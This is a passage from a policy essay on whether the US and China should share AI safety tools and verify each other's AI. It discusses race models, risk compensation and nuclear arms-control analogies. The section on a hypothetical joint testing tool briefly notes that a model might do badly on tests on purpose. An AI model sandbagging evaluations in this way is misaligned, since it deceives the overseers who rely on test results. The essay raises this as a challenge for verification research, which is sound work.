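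They think the sharing of knowledge about AI risks can already be verified, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. But they expect better verification tools to help only a little, because the receiver will still find it hard to show that it won't use the knowledge against the sender. This is discouraging for sharing safety tools, since verification may help more with limits on AI.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more skeptical about checking what AI systems will do. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. There is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behavior in advance, and interpretability research isn't mature enough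 to provide conclusive evidence.

The two views are compatible. Chips and electricity are physical, so inspectors may learn to measure how much computing a country does long before they can predict how a model will behave.

### Brundage's case for research

Brundage argued before the November 2024 US election that finding credible ways to show that AI projects are harmless was urgent. He has since co-written both 2025 reports on verification. His main argument is that developers and militaries cut corners on safety when they suspect competitors of doing the same. Better evidence about competitors would let them be more careful without fear of falling behind.

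He wants researchers to work out what information would reassure outsiders without exposing too many secrets, and governments to keep better track of computing power. He also proposes a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers, which might pay someone who revealed a secret data center or reported that a laboratory had shown its auditors a different model from the one it was using.

Brundage also calls for prominent trials, inspired by the joint American and Soviet nuclear tests of 1988. The trials would begin with commercial AI, and militaries might eventually test each other's systems. The 1988 tests are encouraging because scientists on both sides solved a problem their governments had argued about for years. But they took place after relations had begun to improve, and a trial between more hostile governments might never start.

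Brundage accepts that good methods might go unused. A military may want its AI to look threatening in order to deter an attack, or it may refuse to send a convincing signal because doing so would reduce its flexibility. Still, the research seems worthwhile, because governments that later want to reassure each other will need methods that engineers have already tested.

### A hypothetical joint testing tool

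Suppose the United States and China build a tool to check whether an AI model could help an amateur attack a power grid. Each government writes half of the test questions, and a model passes if it correctly answers fewer than an agreed number.

**Backdoors.** The model's owner fears that the tool will be used to steal the model, and the other government fears that the owner will rig the result. Engineers from both countries therefore write the software together, publish the code, and run it on computers in a third country. The owner checks ten identical computers, and the other government picks one for the test and two to take apart. Only the word "pass" or "fail" leaves the room, which also keeps each government's questions secret from the other.

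The owner could still cheat by submitting a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Inspectors would need to confirm that the owner's data centers were running the tested model, and the technology for that isn't ready. A model might also do badly on purpose, which Harack and colleagues list among the open-ended challenges of testing.

A developer that wanted a model to be good at cyberattacks could use the tool to find the model's most dangerous version. The governments therefore allow each developer only four tests a year. A developer with 200 versions would get a one-word answer about four of them.

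Joining the project is weak evidence of peaceful intent if an aggressive government would probably join too. Suppose a peaceful government has a 90% chance of joining and an aggressive one 80%, the same chances as for sharing the safety device in the earlier example. When the United States joins, China's estimate of the probability that the United States is peaceful rises only from 50% to 53%, as it did in that example.

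The governments then add a condition that each must tell the other about any flaws it knows of in the software that runs the other's power grid. Suppose that, among governments that join, 70% of peaceful ones would comply but only 30% of aggressive ones, because complying would mean losing a way to attack. If the United States complies, China's estimate rises to 72%. But an aggressor might reveal a few flaws and keep the rest secret. If 60% of aggressive governments would do that, and China couldn't tell the difference, its estimate would rise only to 57%.

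**Changing intentions.** If a peaceful American government had a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, China's estimate that it was peaceful would fall from 72% to 59% in four years without new evidence. The two governments therefore test their new models and report new flaws every year. If the United States stopped, China would be warned, though it might not know whether the cause was a hostile plan or a budget cut. China could still use its own copy of the tool to test Chinese models.

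## Is sharing worthwhile if it does not prove intent?

The hypothetical joint testing tool would barely change China's view of American intentions, but it might still catch a model that could help an amateur attack a power grid. Both governments could want to catch such a model even if each believed the other was hostile. A dangerous model can harm people outside the country that built it, and a criminal who steals one can use it anywhere. Both governments could also want warnings of accidents and someone to call in a crisis.

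### Two proposals for US-China talks

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes what he calls "AI safety in parallel." He studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He wants each country to make its AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. They would exchange information about new threats and tests for dangerous abilities, and each would learn what precautions the other is taking. Without that knowledge, he argues, leaders will assume that the other side is ignoring safety altogether, and race harder.

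Sheehan wants the talks to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks, not in its intentions, and he doesn't expect them to create trust. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a risk, the Americans can't take their word for it, but they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether the officials have thought seriously about it.

Brookings endorses the idea of parallel action and also wants a regular exchange of methods in which neither side trades concessions. Both proposals would keep American chip controls out of the talks. They differ mainly in three ways:

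| | Sheehan | Brookings |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Unrealistic and unnecessary at this point | Regular contact might slowly restore a minimum of trust, which could allow talks about red lines |
| **Subjects** | Technical safety, and lessons from China's system for registering and testing models | A short list of technical risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure |
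| **Helping the rival's AI improve** | Share techniques only if they add far more safety than capability | Sets no similar test |

Sheehan's expectations about trust seem more realistic, since the earlier nuclear dialogues between American and Chinese experts improved understanding without much reducing mistrust. Brookings gives more attention to who should attend, and wants senior officials and technical experts from both countries. That mix matters if the contacts are to be useful in a crisis, which requires both technical understanding and the authority to act.

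Sheehan says the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Weighing the safety gain against the capability gain is sensible, but the two percentages measure different things. Making a rival's model 2% more capable could matter a great deal if the race is close and hardly at all if one side is far ahead.

Sharing can also teach the sender about the recipient. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* models countries that give technical help to a state considering nuclear weapons. The help speeds up the state's program, but it also shows the donors how competent its scientists are, so they can judge what else to offer. Donors sometimes find this information valuable enough to justify helping, even though their help can lead to a bomb.

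### When safety encourages risk

The best-known argument that safety measures can backfire comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he found signs that American drivers had taken more risks since the government began regulating car safety. A seatbelt does nothing for pedestrians, but it makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, who may therefore drive faster. Economists call this behavior risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. According to a critic, Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that more deaths outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

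Later research on ordinary drivers mostly contradicts him. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022), which used American data from 1983 to 2019, found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a seatbelt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. Most of its estimates showed no increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but a few showed one.

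Racing drivers may be a better comparison for AI developers, because they gain by going faster than their competitors. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. It estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

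The nuclear version of Peltzman's argument is that a country with better locks may keep its weapons closer to launch, as American officials feared Pakistan would. Suppose a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles and has a 0.2% chance each year of an unauthorized launch. It then installs locks and, because it trusts them, puts its missiles on alert. The chance of an unauthorized launch falls to 0.05%, but its leaders now have a 0.3% chance of launching by mistake after a false warning, which the locks can't prevent. The total risk rises from 0.2% to 0.35%.

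If the country was going to put its missiles on alert anyway, the locks would only help. Governments sometimes accept such risks without good safeguards. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if the Soviets invaded, even though he knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish and start a war.

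Stafford and his co-authors model two states that can use the most powerful version of a new technology immediately, use a weaker but safer version, or wait until they understand it better. In one example with fairly low hostility, neither state uses the most powerful version before mastering it if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If researchers reduce that chance to just under 17%, both states use it immediately, and the overall risk of disaster rises.

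Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager and others. According to the announcement, safety improvements are highly unlikely to increase risk outright in practice. More plausibly, competition offsets much of their benefit, leaving AI systems about as risky as before. Safety improvements may help most when developers are already reckless, because they then have little more to gain by taking extra risks.

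### Speed, safety and the size of the lead

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) provides a model for calculating the effect of sharing. Two states compete to build a powerful technology. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Every unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The winner then uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if its rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much a state minds losing.

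If the better performer always wins and each side knows the other's capability, then

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.6 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, the highest level at which the laggard won't try to overtake it. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.15, which would give it about a 15% chance of success, worth 0.15. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.15 to the laggard, since the leader has a 75% chance of success and the laggard gets 0.2 if the leader succeeds.

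Now add two things to the model. The leader has invented a tool that halves the chance of disaster at any level of safety, and the laggard has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in its own early tests, which the tool would cut to 15%. The leader can keep the tool or share it, and sharing may reduce its lead:

| | Keeps the tool | Shares it, lead stays at 0.6 | Shares it, lead falls to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
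| Leader's safety level | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the leader causes a disaster | 11% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the laggard's tests cause one | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of a disaster from either | 38% | 32% | 41% |

Sharing makes the leader less careful because the laggard can now cut corners more safely. With the shared tool, the laggard has a 50% chance of success even if it ignores safety completely, so it will overtake the leader whenever it can. The leader must go fast enough to prevent this, which means its safety level can't exceed its lead.

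Sharing reduces the total risk in this example as long as the lead stays above about 0.46. But that depends on how dangerous the laggard's tests are. If they had only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, sharing the tool would raise the total risk from 20% to 24% even if the lead didn't shrink at all.

Enmity matters too. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the laggard would be content to let the leader win, and the leader could be fully safe with or without sharing. Sharing would then halve the total risk, from 30% to 15%. The example also assumes that the better performer always wins. If luck mattered more, each side would gain less by skimping on safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both would usually be more careful.

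Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied what happens when rivals learn each other's capabilities, which is relevant to sharing monitoring data. Rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety to win when they discover they are close. Openness is therefore riskier than secrecy only in very decisive races, where a small lead almost guarantees victory. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviets had only 4 of these missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race.

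A smaller lead isn't always more dangerous. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a capable laggard that is very hostile to the leader may gamble on an unsafe technology because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it becomes more cautious because it can wait without expecting to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to take more risks. So a sender can't assume that helping its rival catch up will make a disaster more likely, though it may have other reasons to keep its lead.

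### Sharing in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a leading state shares some of its discoveries in return for the laggard giving up the race for the most powerful technology. In each period, both states decide whether to do research, which can produce a discovery or an accident that harms both. Under the deal, only the leader does research, and it shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The leader stops sharing if the laggard does research, and the laggard starts racing again if the leader stops sharing.

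A deal to share technology doesn't require either side to believe that the other is peaceful, because each keeps the deal to avoid a race. But the deal may work only when the lead is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the deal works if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing.

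Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may not work, because the leader would get further ahead and eventually have no reason to keep paying. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. Stafford and Trager also found cases in which the deal holds even though one side can't observe the other's research.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Some studies they cite found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and acquire weapons, but one of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons program.

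A similar deal on AI would require the United States or China to give up the race for the most powerful systems, which is far more than Sheehan or Brookings proposes. Sheehan also warns against treating safety as a concession to another country, because he thinks a government that isn't committed to safety will do it badly.

### False confidence

A shared tool can leave the receiver worse off if the receiver relies on it too much. Suppose a country's own tests catch 60% of dangerous models, and its rival supplies a test that supposedly catches 90%. If the country uses both and they fail independently, it will miss only 4% of dangerous models. If it drops its own tests to save money, it will miss 10%, which is still better than before. But if it drops its own tests and the rival's test catches only 50%, it will miss half of all dangerous models, compared with 40% before it accepted help. This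 could happen even if the rival was honest, because the test may work less well on the receiver's models.

The receiver can also become too confident about the sender. Suppose the evidence justifies only a 53% estimate of peaceful intent, as in the earlier example, but a grateful government raises its estimate to 80%. It would then put the chance of facing an aggressor at 20% instead of 47%, and could be in serious danger if it cut its defenses. The receiver would be safer if it kept its own tests and based its defenses on what the sender could do.

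These dangers are more a reason to use shared technology carefully than to avoid sharing it. They also give an honest sender a reason to explain how its tool can fail, even though doing so makes the tool look less impressive.

### A rule for deciding

A sender can first decide whether sharing would be worthwhile if the rival's opinion of it stayed exactly the same:

direct value = harm prevented + value of working contacts − harm from riskier behavior − cost of helping the rival

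Here, "harm prevented" means the harm prevented if the receiver behaves as before, so the formula subtracts risk compensation separately. The cost of helping the rival includes any secrets the sender reveals. If the direct value is positive, the sender should share, and any reassurance is an additional benefit.

If the direct value is negative, the sender should share only if

chance that sharing reassures the rival × value of reassuring it > the shortfall

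Suppose a tool would prevent harm worth 10 to the sender, but riskier behavior would cancel 4 of that benefit. If helping the rival leaves the sender worse off by 3, the direct value is 3, and the sender should share. If it leaves the sender worse off by 8, the direct value is −2. If reassurance is worth 10, sharing is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 20% chance of reassuring the rival. The sender should be able to explain why its gift has that chance, for example because an aggressor would lose something important by making the same gift. It should also subtract for the risk that the gift will cause suspicion, as American nuclear locks did in Pakistan.

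The receiver can use a similar rule by asking whether the technology would be worth using if the sender were hostile. A testing method that the receiver can check and rebuild for itself might well be worth using, while a sealed device that only the sender understands probably would not be.
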